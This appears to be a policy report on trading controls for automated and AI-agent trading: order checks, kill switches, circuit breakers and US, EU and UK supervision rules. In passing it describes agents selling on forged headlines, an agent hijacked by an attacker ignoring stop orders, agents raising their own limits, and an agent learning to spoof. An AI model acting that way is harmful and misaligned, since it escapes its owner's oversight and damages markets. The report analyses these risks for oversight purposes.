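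The timing of the agents' sales mattered most. In the main experiment the agents all had the same four-minute cycle, so all their sales arrived within four minutes of the headline. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. Real customers' agents run on different schedules, and many check the news far less often than every ten minutes.

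Requiring human approval would probably spread the sales out in the same way, though Wang and Saxena did not test it. Customers who answered late might already have read that the headline was false. Wang and Saxena argue that a person cannot review a trading decision that has to happen within a second, but the agents in their study take four minutes to decide, so customers would have time to respond.

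## Order limits, kill switches and trading halts

When nobody approves or monitors a program's orders, only automatic controls can stop a bad trade. A pre-trade control rejects a single order, a kill switch stops one program or firm from trading, and a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone in one share or the whole market. Each responds to different information, so an error that passes one may still trigger another.

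### Checks on each order

A computer can run a pre-trade control in a fraction of a second, so a firm can check every order from a program that trades too fast for a person to approve each one.

| Check | Information it needs | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The current market price | An offer of $100 for a $10 share | A purchase at a price that a spoofer has pushed up |
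| Maximum order size | The order itself | One order for 10,000 shares instead of 100 | A hundred orders for 100 shares each |
| Position limit | Shares held and orders still waiting | Endless purchases of the same share | A small purchase of the wrong share |
| Order-rate limit | The number of orders just sent | A program stuck in a loop | A single huge order |

Position limits are the hardest of these to get right. Suppose a program may hold at most 10,000 shares, already has 8,000, and sends two orders to buy 1,500 each. Either order alone would bring it to 9,500, but together they would bring it to 11,000. The check therefore has to count unfilled orders as if they had already traded.

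A check also has to come after the part of the trading system that fails, and most of Knight Capital's checks did not. A broker can check only the orders that pass through it, so a trader with a $1 million limit at each of two brokers can build up a $2 million position without breaking either limit.

Traders can dismiss a soft limit, as one at Citigroup did, but not a hard one. Someone at the firm needs the authority to change hard limits, because a limit that suits a quiet day may block necessary trades on a volatile one. When an automated agent trades for a retail customer, the customer should have that authority, because limits offer little protection if the agent can raise them itself.

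None of these checks tests whether a trade makes sense. If an agent sells its owner's 300 shares in response to a forged press release, the sale passes all four because the price is current, the order is small and the position shrinks.

### Stopping one program

A kill switch cancels a program's open orders and blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or the trading firm can set it to trigger automatically when the program loses too much money, sends too many orders or loses its connection to the exchange. The firm, its broker and the exchange may each have one.

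A kill switch should not depend on the agent it stops. An agent that an attacker has taken over may ignore an instruction to stop, but blocking its access at the broker works whatever the agent does.

Firms have good reason to use the kill switch before they know what is wrong. Suppose an hour's pause costs a firm $20,000 in lost profit, while one more minute of a serious fault costs $10 million, about what Knight lost per minute. The firm should then expect to save money by stopping if the chance of a serious fault is more than 1 in 500. This calculation covers only the firm's own money, not the harm to the market when many firms stop at once.

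A kill switch leaves a program holding the shares it already has, and it can interrupt a trade halfway. Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares at $10 and is about to sell futures as a hedge when its supervisor stops it. If the price then falls 5%, the firm loses $500 that the hedge would have covered. A switch could sell everything automatically, but this kind of selling caused the deepest falls in the simulated markets with trading agents. Usually a person has to decide what to do with the leftover position.

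### Limit Up-Limit Down

A circuit breaker responds only to prices. It needs no information about who is selling or why, and no trader or broker can override it. American exchanges introduced pauses for single shares after the flash crash of 2010, and in 2013 they began to replace these with a mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down. The official website of the LULD Plan describes how it works:

1. Computers average the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price. They update it only when the new average differs by at least 1%.
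2. They set a price band around the reference price, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. For a large company the band is 5% either way, so a reference price of $25 allows trades between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest sell offer drops to $23.75, the share enters a limit state. Buyers have 15 seconds to accept all the offers at that price, or the sellers can cancel them.
4. If any of those offers remain, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange. It can extend the pause by five minutes.
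5. Trading resumes, normally with an auction on the listing exchange.

The same steps apply in reverse when a price rises. The width of the band depends on the share:

| Previous closing price | Large companies and some funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

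The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for everything in the middle column and for shares of $3 or less in the last column.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists the same percentages and reports 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Only about one limit state in nine led to a pause. A person can do little in 15 seconds, so programs probably ended most of the others. Pauses were rare in large companies, about 1,000 of which had roughly two pauses in total every five days.

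The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, but its members are the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, which run the mechanism. Two SEC economists, Moise and Flaherty (2017), reported more mixed results for its early years in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. They found that prices moved back inside the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses began because buyers had briefly disappeared, not because a company had lost value, though prices might also have recovered without a pause. They found no drop in cancelled trades, their measure of obvious errors, compared with the simpler pauses that came before. The exchanges behind the LULD Plan nevertheless believe it has reduced the harm from sudden price moves.

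### A fall that never triggers a pause

A share can lose much of its value without leaving the band, because the band moves with the average price. Suppose a share falls by $1 a minute, from $105 to $100 over five minutes. If trades were spread evenly over that time, the average price is $102.50. The lower limit is 5% below the average, or $97.38, so the share is still well inside its band. A minute later the price is $99, but the average has also fallen by $1, so the limit is lower too.

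The 1% rule for updates makes the band a little stricter. Just before an update, the reference price can be about $103.50, which puts the lower limit at about $98.35, still below the market price. A share falling at a steady 1% a minute would therefore lose 26% in half an hour without a pause. A steady fall of 1.5% a minute would also stay inside the band, but one of 2% would trigger a pause. Trading often gets busier during a sell-off, and because every trade counts equally, the average then follows the price even more closely.

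For this reason, the exchange pause missed the simulated crashes caused by false headlines. The moving band is still useful, because a fixed band would keep buyers and sellers from agreeing on a new price when a company has really lost a quarter of its value.

A second circuit breaker covers the whole market and does use a fixed starting point, the S&P 500's close on the previous day. Its thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from that close, according to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site. A 7% fall pauses all share trading for 15 minutes. This breaker would catch a slow fall in the whole market, but not in a single company's shares.

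Limit Up-Limit Down covers only the regular trading day, and it doesn't cover options, which some retail agents can now trade. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves fixed overnight price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which are expected to begin on 6 December 2026. Most shares will have a lower limit 20% below the lower of the closing price and the last price at 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $50 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. is $48, it could not trade below $38.40 that night. A steady fall of 1% a minute from $48 would reach this limit in about 22 minutes.

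Reaching the limit at night will not automatically pause trading. The listing exchange can choose to halt trading in the share, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The SEC reasons that trading can resume later, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. A customer whose agent trades while she sleeps would wake to find either that trading in her shares is halted or that they are worth up to 20% less.

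### The pauses of 24 August 2015

The first severe test of these rules came on a Monday morning in 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower. The times below come from the SEC staff's account, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:25–9:30 | Futures on the S&P 500 pause after falling 5% |
| 9:30 | The most traded S&P 500 fund opens 5.2% below Friday's close |
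| by 9:35 | The fund has been down 7.8%; the New York Stock Exchange has opened 38% of its S&P 500 companies |
| by 9:40 | The fund is back above its opening price |
| by 9:45 | The exchange has opened 86% of its S&P 500 companies |

Trading paused 1,278 times on August 24, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 85% of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

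The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the published S&P 500 index had fallen only 5.2%, even though the fund tracking it had fallen by more than 7%. The index took each stock's price from the exchange that listed it, so it still used Friday's prices for New York-listed stocks that had not yet opened. If stocks making up 40% of an index keep their old prices and the rest fall by 8%, the index falls by only 4.8%.

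The New York exchange opened late partly because people helped set its opening prices, especially on volatile days. Their caution therefore left the automatic circuit breaker without the data it needed. Triggering the breaker may not have helped, however, since the fund had already recovered by 9:40.

Missing prices also made funds harder to value. A market maker usually compares a fund's price with the prices of the shares the fund holds, and many of those shares had not opened. But a fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed companies also swung wildly, even though Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses in funds came from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity.

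### Trouble with reopening

Trading proved harder to restart than to stop. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, used collars that limited how far the price in a reopening auction could move from the last price. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $100 but last traded at $70, and the collar allows a rise of 5%. The auction price can't exceed $73.50. Few owners will sell at that price, so buyers are left with unfilled orders and the price soon hits the next upper limit. Getting back to $100 takes eight rises of 5%, and if each brings a five-minute pause, the recovery takes at least 40 minutes.

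The day's figures fit this pattern. In *US Equity Market Structure*, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) count more pauses after price rises (773) than after falls (505). They worked for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and had an interest in blaming market rules. But the SEC's staff also concluded that Arca's rules had slowed the rebound, according to FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, and Arca later proposed wider collars.

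The collars helped keep Arca's reopening prices much less variable than those on other exchanges, although its auctions left many orders unmatched, as The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports. ICI, a trade body for investment funds, argued that the halts themselves had worked and that the trouble came from exchanges using different rules to reopen.

### Rushing to sell before a halt

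A halt can also cause selling if traders expect it. An investor who fears being stuck with a falling share may sell before trading stops, and her sale moves the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the feedback model, g rises as the price nears the limit, because each fall gives more people a reason to sell.

Evidence that circuit breakers and price limits calm markets is mixed. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 review, notes that some countries with strict circuit breakers, including France and Switzerland, had among the largest losses around the 1987 crash, though this doesn't show that the breakers caused the losses. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, and falling prices triggered it on the first day. The authorities dropped it within the week. However, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues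 that the daily limits on individual Chinese shares tend to calm trading as prices approach them, though it acknowledges that earlier studies disagree.

Simulations can't settle the matter either. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that when simulated traders sold to limit their losses, price limits and trading pauses prevented falls about equally well if their settings matched. But it warns that in real markets some traders hurry to sell when an index nears its threshold.

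Traders probably fear getting stuck less when a pause lasts five minutes than when a limit can block sales for the rest of the day, so Limit Up-Limit Down should cause less of a rush to sell than the overnight halts, which can last until 4 a.m. Trading agents could change this if their owners tell them never to be caught in a halt, because an agent can calculate exactly how far a share is from its band and sell just before it gets there.

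### Where human judgement returns

A computer can stop trading when a price moves 5%, but the size of the move doesn't show what the share is worth when trading resumes. Traders may need to check the news and their own data to judge that, as they did in the 2010 crash. A five-minute pause gives a professional time to make a telephone call. After the false report of explosions at the White House in 2013, a pause from 13:10 to 13:15 would have ended three minutes after the Associated Press denied the report, but the 1% fall in prices was far too small to trigger one.

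A program calculates the price in the reopening auction, but the result depends on whether anyone is willing to buy, and after a crash the buyer is often a person who has decided that the price is too low. The listing exchange can extend the pause if it needs more time. Neither the auction nor a longer pause helps a customer who is asleep, unless she has told her agent what to do after a halt.

In 2010, when a share's price moved too far, the New York Stock Exchange briefly switched off automatic trading in it so that market makers could look for buyers by hand without a complete halt. Other exchanges carried on at full speed, so on the day of the flash crash orders could go there instead, where buyers were disappearing. The New York Stock Exchange argued that its slower trading protected prices, while rivals said that it drove orders into thinner markets. Limit Up-Limit Down instead requires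 every exchange to pause trading in the share, so traders cannot avoid the delay by going elsewhere.

### A market-wide stop for AI agents

All these controls apply to orders from AI agents in the same way as to any other orders. In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asked in June 2026 whether markets need an emergency stop specifically for AI, which could restrict or halt trading everywhere if AI models malfunctioned and caused a "market meltdown". She also said that relying on a human in the loop for all agents' actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

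Breeden described the stop as something to explore with simulations, and did not specify what would trigger it, who would control it or which orders it would block. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a possible change of course, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. A parliamentary committee had criticised the Bank's "wait-and-see approach" in January, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

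Thousands of agents that run on the same model could drive down a company's share price without breaching the price band if they sold slowly enough. A regulator who could see that the sales came from the same model might stop them before the price fell far, while letting other investors keep trading.

An exchange can't easily tell which orders come from agents. An order to buy 100 shares looks the same whether a person, a few lines of code or a language model decided on it. Brokers such as Robinhood know which of their accounts belong to agents and could block them. In professional firms, AI is often a small module inside a larger system, and a trader may type in an order that a model suggested. A rule could require firms to label such orders, but firms would have to agree on how much AI involvement makes an order count as an agent's. The companies that supply the models could cut off a faulty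 one, but customers who use it for other work would lose it too, and copies on a firm's own computers would keep running.

A stop could also trap investors. Someone whose agent held a failing company's shares would need another way to sell, and someone whose agent had completed half of a hedge would need to finish it by hand. Thousands of customers might try to place these trades through their brokers' apps at the same time.

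Stopping agents would remove their buy orders along with their sales. In the earlier example, g is 0.5 and an initial fall of 2% grows to 4%. If agents make $10 million of the $50 million of sales that each 1% fall triggers, but also supply 40% of the buy orders, then after a stop the remaining $40 million of sales would move the price more than the full $50 million did. This would raise g to about 0.67 and the total fall to 6%. A stop would help only if the agents' share of the sales were larger than their share of the buy orders. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A stop would remove the liquidity that agents supply all at once.

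No single authority can halt every market. When the pound crashed in 2016, the futures exchange paused trading for ten seconds while the price kept falling on other platforms. Crypto exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and on a public blockchain there may be nobody a regulator can order to stop. Agents blocked in London could sell a related asset elsewhere, and lower prices would spread back to London when trading resumed there.

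Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calls for separate market segments that preserve a human fallback. If people already traded in a segment without agents, investors would still have somewhere to sell when the agents stopped. Keeping enough buyers and sellers there would be difficult on ordinary days, when trading alongside the agents might be cheaper.

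## The legal duty to supervise, and who is responsible

The law requires many of the trading controls that professional firms use, and in some places it also requires people to watch the trading. But none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a person to approve each order.

These rules impose three duties. Suppose a firm's program buys a hundred times too many shares. A duty to have controls means the firm must already have set a limit that could reject the order. A duty to have people watching means someone competent must have been in a position to see the alert and stop the program. A duty to answer for the result means the firm can face a penalty or have to pay compensation even if nobody was watching. A firm can meet one duty and fail another. Citigroup had two monitoring teams in May 2022, but neither stopped the mistaken sale.

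### American rules for shares

The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one, and it mainly requires controls. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. A retail customer's AI agent therefore can't run the checks on its own orders.

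The rule requires less of people. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, but the rule sets no deadline for reading them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. A broker could let a program trade unwatched for hours without breaking any specific requirement, though the SEC could argue afterwards that the broker's supervision did not meet the general standard of being "reasonably designed".

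FINRA, the brokers' regulator, also requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business, under Rule 3110. Since 2017, employees primarily responsible for designing a trading algorithm, or for supervising that work day to day, have had to register as securities traders. It is less clear who designs the strategy when an employee writes a paragraph of instructions for a language model. The employee is the most likely candidate, since the engineers who trained the model don't work for the broker.

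FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks. It suggests, but does not require, that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described trade execution agents as working with "varying levels of human oversight", without setting a minimum.

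FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said on 15 October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He wanted firms to have accountable people who look at the results, and expected this to matter more as systems become more autonomous. The law firm Debevoise had reached the same view of existing duties a year earlier in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025).

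A firm that uses software to raise alerts but does not follow them up has not satisfied its duty to supervise. In November 2026 FINRA fined a broker $4.2 million for several alleged failings, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). One was a failure to investigate in time an account that set off nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulation in about 18 months, or roughly 35 per trading day. The broker neither admitted nor denied the findings.

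### American rules for futures

In 2015 the CFTC proposed much stricter rules. More automated trading firms would have had to register with it, meet detailed standards for testing and controls, and let it inspect their source code without a subpoena. The industry strongly opposed the source code inspections. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan and adopted three principles for exchanges instead.

Under these principles, an exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must put every electronic order through pre-trade controls and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The exchange chooses the details. The principles do not require a trading firm to have a person watching its trading. Firms registered with the CFTC, such as futures brokers, have a separate duty to supervise their business diligently, and the agency penalised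 JPMorgan in 2024 for failing to do so. But many firms that trade only their own money don't have to register, so that duty doesn't apply to them.

In a December 2024 letter, CFTC staff reminded registered firms that existing rules apply to their use of AI. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the letter did not explain how rules that depend on a trader's intent apply to autonomous systems.

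### A person at the screen in Europe

European law is more specific about people. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out what investment firms must do when they use trading algorithms:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Staff | Enough people with the skills to manage and monitor the algorithms; compliance staff with at least a general understanding of how they work |
| Kill switch | The ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
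| Repeated trades | After a set number, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Real-time monitoring | The trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor the trading whenever the firm is sending orders |
| Real-time alerts | Within five seconds of the event |
| Surveillance for market abuse | Alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if manual work is involved |
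| Bought or outsourced software | The firm remains fully responsible |

The monitoring requirement means that a human must supervise a European firm's program while it trades. The firm can't leave the program running overnight and check the results in the morning, as a retail customer can. But the regulation doesn't limit how many programs one person may watch, so the trader in charge could be responsible for forty of them.

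Five seconds is also a long time for a fast program. At Knight Capital's average rate, the router would have made about 7,500 trades before an alert was due. Many of the price crashes that Johnson and colleagues counted would already have ended. The deadline is therefore useful mainly for problems that last minutes, and the automatic checks have to handle the shorter ones.

The rule on repeated trades comes closest to requiring a human in the loop, because a person has to allow the next batch to begin. It suits errors like Knight's, where the router kept repeating small trades that each looked acceptable. But the firm chooses the number of repetitions, and a very high number would make the rule useless.

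The EU's AI Act also has an article on human oversight, but it generally doesn't apply to trading. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not buying and selling securities. Trading programs fall under the older trading regulation, which already requires staff to monitor them and a way to stop them, so their exclusion from Article 14 matters less than it otherwise would.

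### Britain's accountable managers

Britain kept its own version of the trading regulation when it left the EU. The FCA can also take action against individual senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they run. Firms must certify that the people who approve a trading algorithm for use are fit to do so. These people approve the program once or after a major change, but they do not approve its orders.

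In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. At some firms, compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the traders. Some annual self-assessments were incomplete, and some firms' surveillance had not kept pace with their growth. Ten firms are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, but the review shows that the staff a firm is required to employ may be unable to do the job.

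The FCA has since applied the same approach to AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, its risks, and the controls that would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

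### A customer's own agent

Nearly all of these duties fall on firms. A customer whose agent trades from her laptop isn't required to have trained staff, an independent risk team or a kill switch that works within seconds. Finder reports that about 200,000 people had already opened agent accounts at Robinhood, and that these accounts had generated more than $1.6 billion of trades, or about $8,000 per account.

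If an agent makes a bad trade, four parties might have to answer for it:

| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | She chose the agent, its goal and its limits | She may not understand how it works or have wanted the trade |
| Broker | It let the agent place orders and already has legal duties | It may not have chosen the agent or be able to inspect it |
| Agent's developer | It wrote the instructions and connected the tools | It may have no licence, or may be the customer herself |
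| Model provider | It trained the model that made the decision | It sells a general-purpose model and may know nothing about the account |

In its terms, Robinhood tells the customer that "all investment decisions are yours" and that she assumes all risk for the agent's trades. Suppose she tells the agent to buy $100 of ROAR, and it buys 100 shares at $50 each instead. If she has $5,000 in the account, the order may pass every check at the broker, and under these terms she bears any loss.

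A contract between a customer and her broker can't cancel the broker's duties to regulators. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or FINRA's. Robinhood can decline to audit an outside agent's reasoning, but the agent's orders remain subject to the market access rule and to surveillance for manipulation. Retail brokers often pass orders to other firms to execute. The market access rule binds whichever broker has access to the exchange, and that broker may not know that an agent placed the order.

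The developer's position is less settled. American law generally treats a company as an investment adviser if it is in the business of advising others about securities for pay. LexBlog says the adviser might be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. It predicts that the SEC will decide this case by case, with years of litigation. A company that sells subscriptions to a stock-picking agent looks much more like an adviser than one that sells a general model that a customer happens to use to pick stocks.

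In copy trading, a program repeats another trader's orders in a customer's account. European regulators treat this as portfolio management, which requires a licence, if the customer takes no action before each trade. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a trading agent for customers could need a licence once it lets them turn off approvals. The approval step may therefore change who is legally responsible, even if the customer approves every trade without reading it.

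According to The Paypers, the FCA has warned technology companies that they may need a licence whatever they call themselves, and that it will intervene if necessary. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what its agent does. An agent that gives financial advice may require one, while an agent that explains a company's accounts may not.

### When the broker supplies the agent

Robinhood's argument that it has nothing to do with the agent is stronger for agents that customers bring from outside than for those inside Robinhood's own app. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees' tests of an early version of the in-app agent, and customers' terms may differ. Under that agreement, an outside company supplies the language model, while Robinhood provides and operates the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. Robinhood also logs and keeps every interaction, so it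 has the records it would need to supervise the agent.

The testing agreement states that the agent does not give investment advice or recommendations. The SEC's best-interest rule applies when a broker recommends a trade to a retail customer, but whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on the circumstances, including how closely it is tailored to the customer. If an agent in a broker's app studies a customer's portfolio and proposes a particular share, the proposal comes close to a recommendation, even if the agreement states otherwise.

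The agreement also makes testers responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". This can settle who bears the consequences between a tester and Robinhood, but it can't make the tester guilty of spoofing in the futures market if the agent learned to spoof by itself, because that offence requires intent.

Under the same terms, switching the agent off stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received, so a tester who noticed a mistake would have had to cancel those orders separately. Scheduled tasks could run as often as once a minute and place several trades each time. During some of the testing, the approval setting might not have worked at all.

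### Questions to the SEC, and a forum at the CFTC

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about trading agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether a broker's duties shrink when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required order-size limits, approval procedures or transaction logs, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on rumours or hidden instructions. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

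They asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that date, the SEC had published none, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog. The SEC may have answered privately.

Atkins had already rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules in May, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, though he thought the speed at which AI could spread errors was new. One possible rule would clarify when software for placing trades makes its provider a broker, which could answer part of the letter's question about developers.

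Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, offered the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s as a model. The SEC dealt with those systems through individual letters for several years before it wrote a framework, which gave regulators time to learn how the systems worked. But the letters went to companies that had approached the SEC, and someone who connects a general-purpose AI model to a brokerage account has little reason to contact the agency.

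The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, seems more willing to write new rules. He has indicated that the agency may adopt some for AI in trading and financial advice, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. On 28 October the CFTC held a forum. Its agenda, as reported beforehand in EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), included whether and how CFTC rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for others. Selig promised a "grounded" approach that also considered the risks, and he invited the industry's views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

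### Knowing that the customer is an agent

Any rule for software agents depends on recognising them. Brokers already have to verify their customers' identities, and a similar check for agents is called "know your agent". The FCA has asked firms to work out how they would determine whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do.

An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks just like the customer to the broker, so the broker can't set a lower limit for the agent alone or block it without blocking her too. Charles Schwab, a much larger broker than Robinhood, has started to block such agents, according to Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*. Schwab plans to offer a controlled connection instead that would let an outside model read balances or research but not move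 money.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, also refused to let just any outside agent into the bank's systems. He told customers who give such agents access to their accounts that "there's a liability transfer". He may or may not be legally correct, but refusing access prevents an agent's mistake, so nobody has to argue later about who pays for it. It also denies customers a service that some of them want, and they can move their money to a broker that offers it.

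### How much human oversight regulators want

Regulators' statements about human oversight in 2026 can sound contradictory, partly because they are talking about different duties:

| Source | Position | What a person would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Breeden, Bank of England | A human in the loop for all agents' actions is "unlikely to be realistic" | Not approve every action |
| AFM, the Dutch markets regulator | Firms must set boundaries and keep human oversight visible and effective | Watch, and step in when needed |
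| Financial Stability Board | Firms should define the conditions that require human approval | Approve the riskier actions |
| FCA | The firm and its senior managers remain responsible | Answer for the result |

Breeden was talking about approval for every action, which AFM doesn't require. According to GRC Report, AFM wants firms to be able to intervene when systems behave unexpectedly, but doesn't prescribe how. A human on the loop could satisfy both. The disagreement is over which decisions a person must still approve in advance.

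The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, issued its final guidance in October. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that it advises financial firms to decide in advance, based on the risk of each use, when an AI agent must ask for human approval. National regulators would have to turn this recommendation into law to make it binding.

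Suppose an agent sends 40 orders a day of $100 each. A rule that requires approval for orders above $500 would never apply, even if the agent were buying the same share repeatedly. A rule that requires approval once the day's purchases reach $1,000 would stop it after the tenth order. The customer would get one request, instead of the 40 needed to approve each order separately, and might be more likely to read it. The broker would have to enforce the threshold, because an agent that misread its other instructions could also misread the instruction to ask for approval.

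The Board dropped an earlier recommendation that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a manager who tells a junior trader to buy shares in small AI suppliers can usually assume he won't put the whole fund into one of them, but she would have to write that limit down for an agent.

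The FCA's position has a different weakness. A manager who is responsible for a program may never see its orders, and a penalty years later doesn't recover a loss that took 14 minutes. Personal responsibility can still help beforehand by giving her a reason to pay for better controls and competent staff, but only if she understands the system well enough to know what to pay for.

Holding each firm responsible separately also works poorly when many firms make the same reasonable choice. The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to review how AI could change retail finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes a warning that risks could shift from individual firms to the whole system, for instance because firms rely on similar models. If fifty firms each test the same model carefully and it then sells at all of them at once, every senior manager may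 have taken reasonable steps. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review's fifth priority recommendation was that the FCA develop a trusted framework for agents in finance.

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England's "wait-and-see approach" and said in January that it was not confident the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident, as Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reported. The Bank replied on 1 April with a letter describing its work on AI, which Breeden called a "considerable programme" in her June speech. She also accepted part of the criticism in that speech, saying that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.
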